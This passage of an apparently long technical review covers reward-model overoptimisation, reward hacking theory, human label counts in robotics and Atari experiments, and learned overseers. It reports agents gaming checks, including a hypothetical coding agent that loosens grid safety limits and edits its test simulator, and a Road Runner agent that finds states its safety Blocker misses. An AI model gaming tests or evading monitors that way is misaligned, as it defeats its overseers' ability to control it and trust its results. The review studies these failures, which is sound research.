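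Light-tailed errors are less dangerous. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as developers relax the penalty. Without independence, this result can fail even if the error averages zero at every level of true reward. In their counterexample, true rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers receive none. A score above 6 is then over a million times more likely to come from an answer in the first group than from one with no error. However high the developer sets the cut-off, nearly all the selected answers have true rewards of at most 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average true reward as 0, and a direct calculation gives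 1. With either figure, raising the cut-off eventually stops helping.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, both on random text and on text from a language model. A search for high-scoring inputs found none that would let a policy raise its average score much while staying close to the original model. Giving the best input found as 1 per cent of answers would raise the average score by only 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it cannot exclude worse cases. If errors in practice were both light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the overoptimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured should not have occurred, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward.

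### A wrong model of the person

Some errors come from the rule that connects people's choices to their preferences. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a given difference in reward always produces the same choice probabilities. Suppose route A is 1 point better than route B, and route C is 0.6 points better than B. People compare C with B in short recordings and pay full attention, so they choose C 64.6 per cent of the time. The recordings of A and B are long, and people guess at random on half of them, so they choose A 61.6 per cent of the time instead of 73.1 per cent. The fitted model puts A 0.47 points above B and C 0.6 points above B, so it ranks C first even though A is best. More labels of the same kind would make these estimates more precise without correcting the ranking.

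If people were equally inattentive in every comparison, the fitted gaps would all shrink, but the ranking of the routes would stay correct. The ranking can become wrong when the error in the assumed model varies with the behaviour being judged.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small, adversarially chosen error in the assumed model of human behaviour can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so better human models would reliably produce better rewards.

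Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the related problem of inferring a reward from a person's behaviour instead of from comparisons. Standard methods assume that the person acts optimally, or nearly optimally with a particular pattern of random mistakes. Skalse and Abate work out exactly how far real behaviour can depart from each assumption before the inferred reward becomes faulty. Both studies concern the step from human behaviour to a reward, so the errors they describe add to those caused by having too few labels.

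### Errors that compound over an episode

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's actions. Suppose a maze agent learns from recordings of an expert who always walks down the middle of the corridor. The agent picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert met. One mistake may take it to a wall that the expert never touched. The recordings don't show what to do there, so the agent may pick a wrong action at every later step. A mistake at step t of an episode of T steps can therefore lead to about T − t more. Summed over all steps, the expected number of wrong actions can reach about εT²/2.

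*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives a general upper bound of εT² on the extra loss, relative to the expert, of a learner trained only on the expert's situations. Here ε is the learner's error rate per step and T is the number of steps. The paper's remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. The bound then becomes about uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss. With ε = 0.0001, going from 100 steps to 1,000 raises the first bound from 1 to 100. If no mistake adds more than 5 to the loss, the second bound rises from 0.05 to 0.5. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u may be as large as T, and DAgger's bound is then no better than the first.

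A frozen feedback model resembles the first kind of learner, because distribution shift exposes it to situations its labels did not cover. Fresh human labels on the current policy's behaviour correspond to DAgger's corrections.

The analogy fails in two respects. First, T is the length of an episode, not the number of training steps, so the theorem does not imply that the damage from a frozen reward model grows with the square of training time. The policy may instead settle on one bad behaviour. Second, an imitator strays into unfamiliar situations by accident, whereas a policy trained on scores moves towards any error that raises them. In the earlier example, an error that affected one answer in a thousand came to affect every answer, and a bound based on accidental mistakes does not cover that case.

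### A fixed objective and a very large set of outcomes

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the most pessimistic of these results. In its model, the designer fixes a proxy reward in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy and the true reward both depend only on the outcome, not on the actions that produced it.

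They compare two ways of acting in ignorance. A robot that takes arbitrary actions falls over and does little harm. A highly capable robot that maximises an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world to suit it, and almost all such arrangements are bad for people. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v, set somewhere between the results of these two approaches. Let q be a number slightly above the average true reward from maximising the best objective chosen without any information about people's wishes. Let p be the highest probability, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments. To keep performance at v or above, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

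(1/p) · [v · log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

With v = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 2.3. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison gives at most one bit, so learning the proxy from comparisons alone would take at least that many comparisons. The factor 1/p is large because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to contain something like a long list of alternatives rather than a single good outcome.

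One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes tests in a simulator. The agent reduces the number of cuts by loosening the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, and it modifies the simulator so the tests still pass. The designer could forbid either trick after noticing it, but could not list every such trick in advance.

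The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. It also assumes that these rewards are unrelated to what the agent can achieve. Marklund and colleagues relax the first assumption by grouping outcomes into cells whose outcomes all have the same reward. The formula still holds, with p now the probability of reaching a cell. They argue that this probability would remain tiny, but they assume that the outcomes in a cell are either all possible or all impossible. If "the lights stay on" were a single cell that the agent could reach half the time, the minimum would fall to about 5 bits. As with the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived, how much the result matters in practice depends on how broadly a reward model can generalise.

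Marklund and colleagues also prove that if some uninformed policies turn out better than others, then for any positive amount of information there is a proxy and a level of optimisation at which the agent does better than it would with no information. Their impossibility result covers only a proxy fixed in advance. They expect an agent to do better if the designer can watch it and correct the objective, or if it can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, but they leave the conditions for this to future work.

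### Proxies that never reverse a ranking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the strictest definition of a harmless proxy. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy can have a higher proxy reward than another but a lower true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either always or never cleans a given room. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner.

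Even the first proxy becomes hackable if the robot can make random choices. A robot that cleans only the attic, on half of days, earns 0.5 on both measures. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0, so the proxy ranks the attic robot higher although its true reward is lower. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policy may be any rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

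The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. In the space of these frequencies, policies with equal true reward lie on parallel planes, and so do policies with equal proxy reward. Unless the two sets of planes are parallel to each other, some small change to a policy raises one reward and lowers the other. The result still holds if the set contains only policies that are close to optimal for the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones.

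With a finite set of policies, any true reward has an informative unhackable proxy, provided the policies' frequencies do not all lie on one straight line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition, which the original theorem omitted, and extends the analysis to agents that train in a learned simulation of their environment. An inaccurate simulation can reverse the ranking of two policies even when the reward is correct, and restricting the agent to finitely many policies does not guarantee that there is an informative simulation that avoids this.

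Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as evidence against the proxy, though training would rarely find such a policy. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Hackability shows only that harm is possible, and a weaker test may suffice in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for the corrected proxy. If that pair is unhackable and the optimal policy has the higher proxy reward, its true reward is at least as high as the reference policy's.

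### Stopping in time

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same space of frequencies to explain why the true reward often rises before it falls. It treats the true reward and the proxy as two directions in that space. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, training towards the proxy from an interior point raises both at first. Eventually the policy reaches a boundary, because it can't take an action more than 100% of the time. Training then continues along the boundary, which may lower the true reward.

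A simplified case with two features illustrates this. Suppose the true reward is accuracy minus 0.3 times flattery, while the proxy is accuracy plus flattery. The weight vectors of the two rewards are about 62 degrees apart. Accuracy can range from 0 to 1 and flattery from 0 to 3. Training raises both features together until each is 1. Accuracy can go no higher, so training then increases only flattery. As flattery rises from 1 to 3, the proxy rises from 2 to 4 and the true reward falls from 0.7 to 0.1.

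Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for a developer who knows the angle is at most θ. Training should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's direction. In this example, the gain is 1.41 per unit at first and 1 along the boundary. The limit is about 1.25, so training stops at the peak. If the developer wrongly believed the angle was at most 40 degrees, the limit would be 0.91, and training would continue past the peak.

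Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states, with pairs of artificial rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. This share depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate for reward models trained on human labels. The stopping rule, given the correct angle, prevented the fall every time. It also stopped many runs that would have kept improving, and the average loss of reward ranged from 10 to 44 per cent across environments. They suggest using the rule to decide when to collect more information about the true reward. With human feedback, that would mean asking people for new labels.

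### Limiting the weight on any one answer

A simpler safeguard limits how many times more often the policy may give any answer than it did at the start. If that ratio never exceeds C, the reward model's average error on the new policy's answers is at most C times its average error on the old policy's. A policy that picks evenly among the 100 highest-scoring answers out of 1,000 has C = 10, so its average error is at most 0.02. It gives the worthless answer 1 per cent of the time, and its true reward is about 0.94, compared with 0.68 for the best KL penalty. Skalse and colleagues list policies of this type, called quantilizers, among the alternatives to maximising a reward. The method would fail if a hundred worthless answers all had scores of 2, but the average error on the old policy's answers would then be 0.2, and a test would be much more likely to reveal it.

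Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, obtain a guarantee from the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under the starting policy. They measure change with the chi-squared divergence, χ². For each answer, it takes the ratio of the new probability to the old one, subtracts 1 and squares the result, and then averages these squares under the starting policy. For tasks with many steps, they apply it to how often the policy takes each action in each situation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the strength of their penalty as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the starting policy. If r is positive, the true reward is sure to improve whenever

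gain in proxy reward > σ · √(1 − r²) · √χ²

Suppose the proxy reward has standard deviation σ and a positive correlation r with the true reward. The part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward then has standard deviation σ√(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of that part by at most σ√(1 − r²)√χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the original. If the average proxy reward rises by more than this, the average true reward must have risen too.

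In the 1,000-answer example, r is about 0.976 and σ about 0.29, so the required gain is roughly 0.063 times √χ². A policy that picks evenly from the top half of the scores has a χ² of 1 and gains 0.25, so the guarantee applies. The policy that always gives the worthless answer has a χ² of 999 and gains only 1.5 of the required 2 or so, so the guarantee correctly excludes it. In experiments on several benchmark tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising changes in the situations a policy visits produced higher true reward than penalising changes in its action probabilities alone. The chi-squared penalty also often did better than one based on KL divergence and was less sensitive to its weight.

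A developer who uses this guarantee has to know the correlation r. They could estimate it by having people score a sample of the starting policy's answers. A sample of 100 of the 1,000 answers would miss the worthless one nine times in ten. When it did, the estimated correlation would be exactly 1, and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

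## How many judgements people gave in control tasks and games

Unlike the theorems, experiments on simulated robots and video games can give actual numbers of labels. In most of these experiments, researchers hide the task's known reward from the learner and use it only for scoring.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the training loop to modern neural networks. The raters were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the better one, declared a tie, or clicked "can't tell". Each answer took three to five seconds on average.

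### Seven hundred comparisons for a simulated robot

The first eight tasks were simulated robotics problems, such as running, swimming and balancing a pole. On each task, one learner received 700 human labels. Others received 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 700 labels, the policies nearly matched policies trained directly on the true reward. With 1,400 scripted labels, they did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

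Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as scripted ones, so 700 human labels were as useful as roughly 350 to 700 scripted labels. The exception was Ant, a walking robot, where human labels did significantly better. The instructions told raters to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which was a useful intermediate goal. The benchmark's own reward included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less. The advantage on Ant therefore seems to come from the instructions, and a script with the same rule might have done as well.

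These efficiency figures are rough. Each human result comes from a single training run, while each scripted result is an average of five runs. On two of the eight tasks, one of the researchers gave the labels.

### Five hours of labels for 900 hours of play

Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human labels for each of seven Atari games, which took people up to about five hours per game. Each policy trained for 50 million time steps, or about 930 hours of play. The clips people saw made up about 0.5% of that experience.

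Results varied more in the games than in robotics. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 scripted labels were enough to match or come close to training on the game's score. Policies reached that level more slowly in Seaquest and Q\*bert, and never reached it in Space Invaders and Breakout. Human labels usually did as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer scripted labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels may have been less effective because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with others working on the same run, or labelled at an uneven pace, which concentrated labels on a narrow range of situations.

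In Q\*bert, the policy trained on human labels never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In the driving game Enduro, a learner that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so its score seldom rises. Human raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their labels outperformed the same kind of learner trained on the true score.

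A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), found that people mislabelled between 5 and 10 per cent of comparisons. Simulated errors at those rates made little difference in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. The follow-up also reports that when Christiano and colleagues' older learner went from 3,300 labels to 5,500, its score stayed the same in four of six games but rose from 5,000 to 13,000 in Q\*bert. The number of labels a game needs also depends partly on the learning algorithm, and changing the algorithm could matter more than adding labels. In Breakout, the older learner scored 20 with either number of labels, while the newer one scored 40 with 3,400 and 100 with 6,800. In BeamRider, the older learner scored 10,000 and the newer one 4,000 or fewer.

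### Labels that come too early

In another test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning of training instead of spreading them out, and performance was poor. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The labels came from a script that made no mistakes, so the failure was almost entirely due to distribution shift, meaning that the labels didn't cover the behaviour the policies developed later in training.

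In their main experiments, the labelling rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to the training time elapsed. On that schedule, an Atari run ten times as long would use less than twice as many labels. However, they chose this schedule themselves and did not test whether the reward model would stay accurate over a run that long.

A later benchmark, B-Pref, held the total number of labels fixed and compared a constant number per session with schedules that began with twice or half as many. In most tasks, neither schedule gave a large gain over the constant rate. Some labels have to be collected after the behaviour has changed, but their exact timing seems to matter less.

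### How later methods cut the count

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made two changes to the loop. First, before anyone gives feedback, the agent explores with an internal reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen. The first clips then show varied behaviour instead of random twitching, so the teacher's choices carry more information. Second, whenever the reward model changes, the method rescores all the agent's past experience so that the policy can keep learning from it.

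With 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher, PEBBLE matched training on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. An updated version of the 2017 method did not match its own true-reward benchmark, even with up to 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also matched true-reward training on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using 2,500 to 10,000 labels for four of them and 25,000 or 50,000 for the other two, sweeping an object into a hole and opening a drawer. At three to five seconds per answer, 50,000 labels would take a person 42 to 69 hours.

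The same work used far fewer human judgements. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, using 200 to teach one simulated robot to wave a leg and 50 to teach another to do a backflip. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for the backflip. No experiment took more than an hour of human time.

Choosing the comparisons carefully helps in some tasks. A common method picks pairs on which several reward models disagree, or for which one model's prediction is close to even. Lee and colleagues found that this beat random choice on a four-legged robot and generally on the harder arm tasks, but made little difference on the easier ones. In the 2017 experiments it sometimes made results worse. Pairs that are hard for the model to rank may also be hard for a person to judge. *SENIOR* (2025) instead selects pairs with visibly different motion, which people can compare easily, and reports faster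 learning from the same feedback in simulation and on real robots.

Another approach is to train on related tasks first. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) pretrains the reward model on data from earlier tasks, then adapts it to a new one with few enough queries for real users to answer. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, prepare the policy in a similar way and choose questions that still identify the new task when some answers are wrong. The new task needs few judgements because earlier tasks have supplied most of the information, so the reduction depends on having suitable earlier tasks.

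Recent work has used even fewer judgements, again by drawing on other information. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers answered 400 queries about a simulated arm opening a window. The method started from a rough hand-written reward and used the answers to correct it. It learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE, which performed poorly with so few labels. The volunteers also saw each clip's total reward as a "soft reference", which may have brought their choices closer to those a script would make.

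*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used five human labels to teach a real robot arm to lift a banana and ten to teach it to open a drawer. Its method, VOTP, also used 50 demonstrations per task, half of them successful, in which a person steered the arm from a keyboard. VOTP itself labelled another 2,000 or 3,000 pairs of clips for each task. Nearly all the feedback was therefore simulated, and the demonstrations probably took more human time than the human labels.

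### Labels against difficulty

| Task | Teacher | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks, 2017 method | People | 700 | Equal to between about 350 and 700 scripted labels on most tasks |
| Seven Atari games, 2017 method | People | 5,500 | From better than true-score training to failure on the first level |
| Simulated walking and running, PEBBLE | Script | 1,400 | Matched true-reward training |
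| Simulated arm, four tasks, PEBBLE | Script | 2,500–10,000 | Matched true-reward training |
| Simulated arm, sweeping and drawer opening, PEBBLE | Script | 25,000–50,000 | Matched true-reward training |
| Simulated arm, window opening, residual reward model | People | 400 | Better than PEBBLE with the same labels |
| Real arm, banana and drawer, VOTP with demonstrations | People | 5 and 10 | Better than training on the human labels alone |

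PEBBLE used the same method throughout but budgeted five to ten times as many labels for the harder arm tasks as for the easier ones. This suggests that harder tasks need more labels, but it doesn't show how many more, because PEBBLE tried only two or three preset budgets per task and did not search for the smallest that would work. B-Pref later gave PEBBLE 10,000 or 20,000 labels for the same sweeping task, with longer clips.

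Across methods, the table shows no visible trend between task difficulty and the number of labels. Opening a drawer is listed with both 50,000 labels and 10, and the difference reflects the demonstrations, equipment and method more than the difficulty of the task. To measure the effect of difficulty, a study would need to keep the learner, clip length and kind of teacher fixed, and find the minimum number of labels for a series of increasingly hard tasks.

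In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) consider an agent that has to learn many types of behaviour, such as running, jumping and flipping. They prove that, in their model, the chance that a comparison is informative about a relevant type is inversely proportional to the number of types. Going from 5 types to 20 would then require about four times as many comparisons. If people instead name the behaviour in a single clip, or mark it as irrelevant, the chance doesn't fall as types are added. The paper's experiments use simulated labels.

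### Scripted teachers with built-in mistakes

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) observes that most robotics research on human preferences uses a known reward function instead of collecting preferences from people, which costs too much. Human trainers appear mainly in small demonstrations, such as teaching a robot to lift its left leg.

In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built scripted teachers that each imitated one human failing. They used these teachers to test PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks.

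| Simulated failing | What the teacher does | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Reverses 10 per cent of its answers | Often poor performance |
| Noisy choice | Chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so close pairs are nearly coin tosses | Often poor performance |
| Ties | Calls two clips equal if their rewards are close | Fairly efficient, and better than perfect answers on the four-legged robot |
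| Skipped queries | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward | Fairly efficient, and better than perfect answers on the four-legged robot |
| Short-sightedness | Gives each step 10 per cent less weight than the one after it | Not grouped with either the harmful or the harmless failings |

The short-sighted teacher puts about 65 per cent of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step clip. The teacher that skips queries sets its threshold at a tenth of the current policy's average reward, so its standard changes with the policy. This resembles Knox and Stone's conjecture that trainers expect more as the agent improves.

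Ties and skipped queries did no harm, even though they withhold information. This is possibly because a perfect teacher picks a winner even when two clips barely differ, and the reward model then learns to exaggerate the difference. Wrong answers were harder to deal with. Christiano and colleagues had designed their reward model assuming that one human answer in ten is random. Lee and colleagues made a similar allowance for the teacher that reverses answers, but it helped very little.

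The 10 per cent error rate is at the upper end of the range the Atari follow-up measured in people, so the damage it causes is relevant to human labelling. But each simulated teacher has only one failing, whereas a real person may have all of them at once. B-Pref also does not simulate teachers who tire, answer late, or disagree with each other.

### Wrong corrections

Errors do less harm when the learner can average over them. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018) studied D-COACH in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*. In this method, a teacher watches the agent act and signals that an action should have been larger or smaller. The policy trains immediately on the corrected action. One version also stores past corrections and keeps training the policy on samples from them.

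Most of the tests used a simulated teacher, a policy that a person had trained with D-COACH. It compared its own action with the agent's and signalled the direction of the difference, with errors at a chosen rate. It also gave feedback less often over time. In Cart-Pole, a pole-balancing task, its probability of giving feedback halved about every 100 seconds.

With the memory, the agent learned more from corrections that were wrong 20 per cent of the time than it did from perfect corrections without the memory. This makes sense for random errors, because if four signals out of five push an action up and the fifth pushes it down by the same amount, the average push is 60 per cent as strong but still in the right direction. The experiment did not include a teacher with a systematic error, such as always being wrong about one bend in a racetrack.

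Ten human teachers with about five minutes of practice trained worse Cart-Pole agents than the error-free simulated teacher did. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues attribute the gap to human mistakes and to a simulated teacher too simple to represent human behaviour. However, an experienced person who gave corrections for about 75 minutes on a car-racing game trained a policy that averaged 903 points over 20 evaluations, where 900 counts as solving the game. The best conventional method in the comparison scored 906, and the others scored between 343 and 838.

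### Replacing people changes the results

Direct comparisons suggest that testing with scripted teachers can mislead researchers about which method works. *Preference Transformer* (2023) measured agreement between human and scripted teachers and found that their preferences differed. Some older methods did better with scripted teachers on easy tasks such as walking, so a test with scripts alone would have overstated how well they work with people. The bias can also go the other way. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one rival method did much worse with a scripted teacher than with human labels, while two others gave similar results with both. A constant discount for human labels, such as the 40 per cent from Atari, would not correct for these differences between methods.

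### Who decides when to give feedback

In the standard loop, the system decides when to ask for feedback. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether this affects the quality of the answers. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates while a humanoid robot carried crates around them. The participants pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button to say whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. For 21 of them, the question appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other 23 opened the question whenever they liked.

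The prompted group gave 9.2 answers on average and the other group 5.2, but 93 per cent of the prompted answers were positive, compared with 78 per cent of the volunteered ones. Afterwards, everyone filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt. The volunteered answers tracked these reports much better than the prompted ones did, and there was weak evidence that they also tracked how close the robot had come to hitting the person. More labels can therefore contain less of the information a developer wants. An answer that is positive 93 per cent of the time carries at most about 0.37 bits of information, and one that is positive 78 per cent of the time carries up to 0.76, so five volunteered answers can carry more information than nine prompted ones.

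The design may exaggerate the difference. The prompts appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have put people in a favourable mood. An automatic stop prevented collisions, so the distance was always "sufficient" in a literal sense. The experiment also measured only the quality of the labels, not of a resulting policy, because no robot learned from the feedback.

Prompting did not measurably increase mental effort, but sessions lasted at most 15 minutes, too short to show how people tire over hours of labelling. Long studies with many people are rare. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 robot studies from 2020 to 2025 that used real participants, and described most of the experiments as pilots with fewer than 25 people.

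People can volunteer feedback by correcting a robot as well as by pressing a button. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats a person's decision to step in and correct a robot arm as a preference for the correction over what the robot was doing. On three real tasks, the robot learned more efficiently and needed less intervention. People can give this feedback as soon as something concerns them, but someone has to watch the robot.

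### Behaviour that a short clip can settle

The tasks that needed few human judgements were ones in which a person can see within seconds which behaviour is better. Christiano and colleagues' instructions simplified the judgement further. For the two-legged walker, raters checked which robot's centre moved further to the right and, if that was roughly a tie, which was higher. The researchers also dropped the benchmark's penalty for large motor forces, because a viewer cannot see them. The raters were therefore applying a stated criterion, which is easier to learn from than unstated preferences. Q\*bert, where a short clip could be hard to interpret, was the game in which 5,500 human labels failed.

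Even in these simple tasks, the written reward sometimes differs from what people want. PEBBLE's developers trained an agent on the benchmark's own reward for walking, and it got the maximum score while using only one leg. A scripted teacher based on that reward would have approved of this gait. After 200 comparisons from a person, the agent walked on both legs.

Researchers used between 50 and 1,300 comparisons to train behaviours with no written reward, such as backflips, leg-waving and driving level with other cars. They labelled the comparisons themselves and checked the results by watching videos. The videos are reasonable evidence for a backflip, because anyone can see whether the robot lands upright. They would be much weaker evidence for a task with hidden flaws, since someone who misses a flaw while labelling will probably miss it in the final video too.

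## When a learned copy takes over from the human trainer

In experiments with comparisons, people usually kept labelling while the policy was still learning. A learned copy of the trainer could let them stop earlier. Several research groups have tried this after anywhere from a few minutes to about five hours of human supervision. In some experiments the copy only blocks dangerous actions, while in others it supplies part of the reward or suggests better actions. The damage its mistakes can do depends on its role.

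### A network that vetoes dangerous actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, asked whether an agent could learn an Atari game without a single catastrophe, even at the start of training. They chose one catastrophe for each of three games. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird, the bird must not lose a life on the first level. The training had three stages:

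1. For 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty.
2. The game paused while a neural network, the Blocker, learned to predict which actions the overseer would block. A missed catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, so the researchers chose a threshold that made the Blocker veto too much rather than too little, as long as the agent could still learn the game.
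3. The Blocker took over for 12 to 24 hours, with the game at its usual speed.

The game's own score remained the reward throughout, so the Blocker only had to detect imminent danger and did not need to model good play. The researchers picked dangers that an agent can still avoid at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

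In Pong and Space Invaders, agents with oversight caused no catastrophes and still played well, while agents without it caused more than 10,000 in each game. Without retraining, the Pong Blocker also worked on agents of other designs, including one that had previously earned points for entering the forbidden zone.

An agent that keeps learning needs the Blocker permanently, even if it also learns from penalties. Saunders and colleagues tested agents that still received large penalties but faced no veto after the human overseer left. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped causing them. In Pong this was because they forgot what they had learned. Once an agent avoids the zone, it stops collecting examples of what happens there, and later training can overwrite the lesson. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking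 a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The agents stopped taking catastrophic actions only when the researchers switched off both further learning and random choice.

### A new way of dying in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the agent has an incentive to get past the Blocker. If the bird dies at the right moment, the agent repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than it would on the unfamiliar second level.

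An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose to almost the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The screen looks unusual when the agent is in that position, which is probably why the Blocker did not stop it.

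The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames that the Blocker had trained on, then retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight. Even at 0.0001 per frame, the agent would die about 1,600 times over another 16 million frames.

The early Blocker would have passed most tests at the time of the handover. It failed only after the agent had played 800 times as many frames as the overseer had labelled. By then, the agent had in effect searched the game for the Blocker's mistakes, through random exploration and the incentive to score extra points. An ordinary agent has no such incentive in Pong, although the Pong Blocker also worked against the agent that had previously sought out the zone.

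### Why a safer learner makes labels more expensive

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs for each observation, N is the number of catastrophic actions the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person must watch for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, N was 120 and ρ was 166. Their product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, of human time.

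After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had mostly learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful when the overseer started, the Blocker would still have needed 120 examples, but each would have taken 100,000 observations to find. The overseer would have had to watch for 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or roughly 110 days without a break.

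Training a guard against an agent's remaining lapses therefore takes more human time when the agent behaves better. Faster learning can have the same effect, because the agent soon stops making the mistakes that the guard needs to learn from. Dangers that appear late in a task also take a lot of human time. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. The researchers estimate that watching all of them would take a person at least a year. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years.

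Testing the Blocker also requires examples of catastrophes. If it stopped 120 out of 120 new ones, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.5 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 catastrophes without a miss. At the same 0.8 seconds per observation, collecting them would take 111 hours of watching when ρ is 166 and more than seven years when ρ is 100,000. Even this test would cover only the kinds of catastrophe in the sample, and the Road Runner agent found a new kind.

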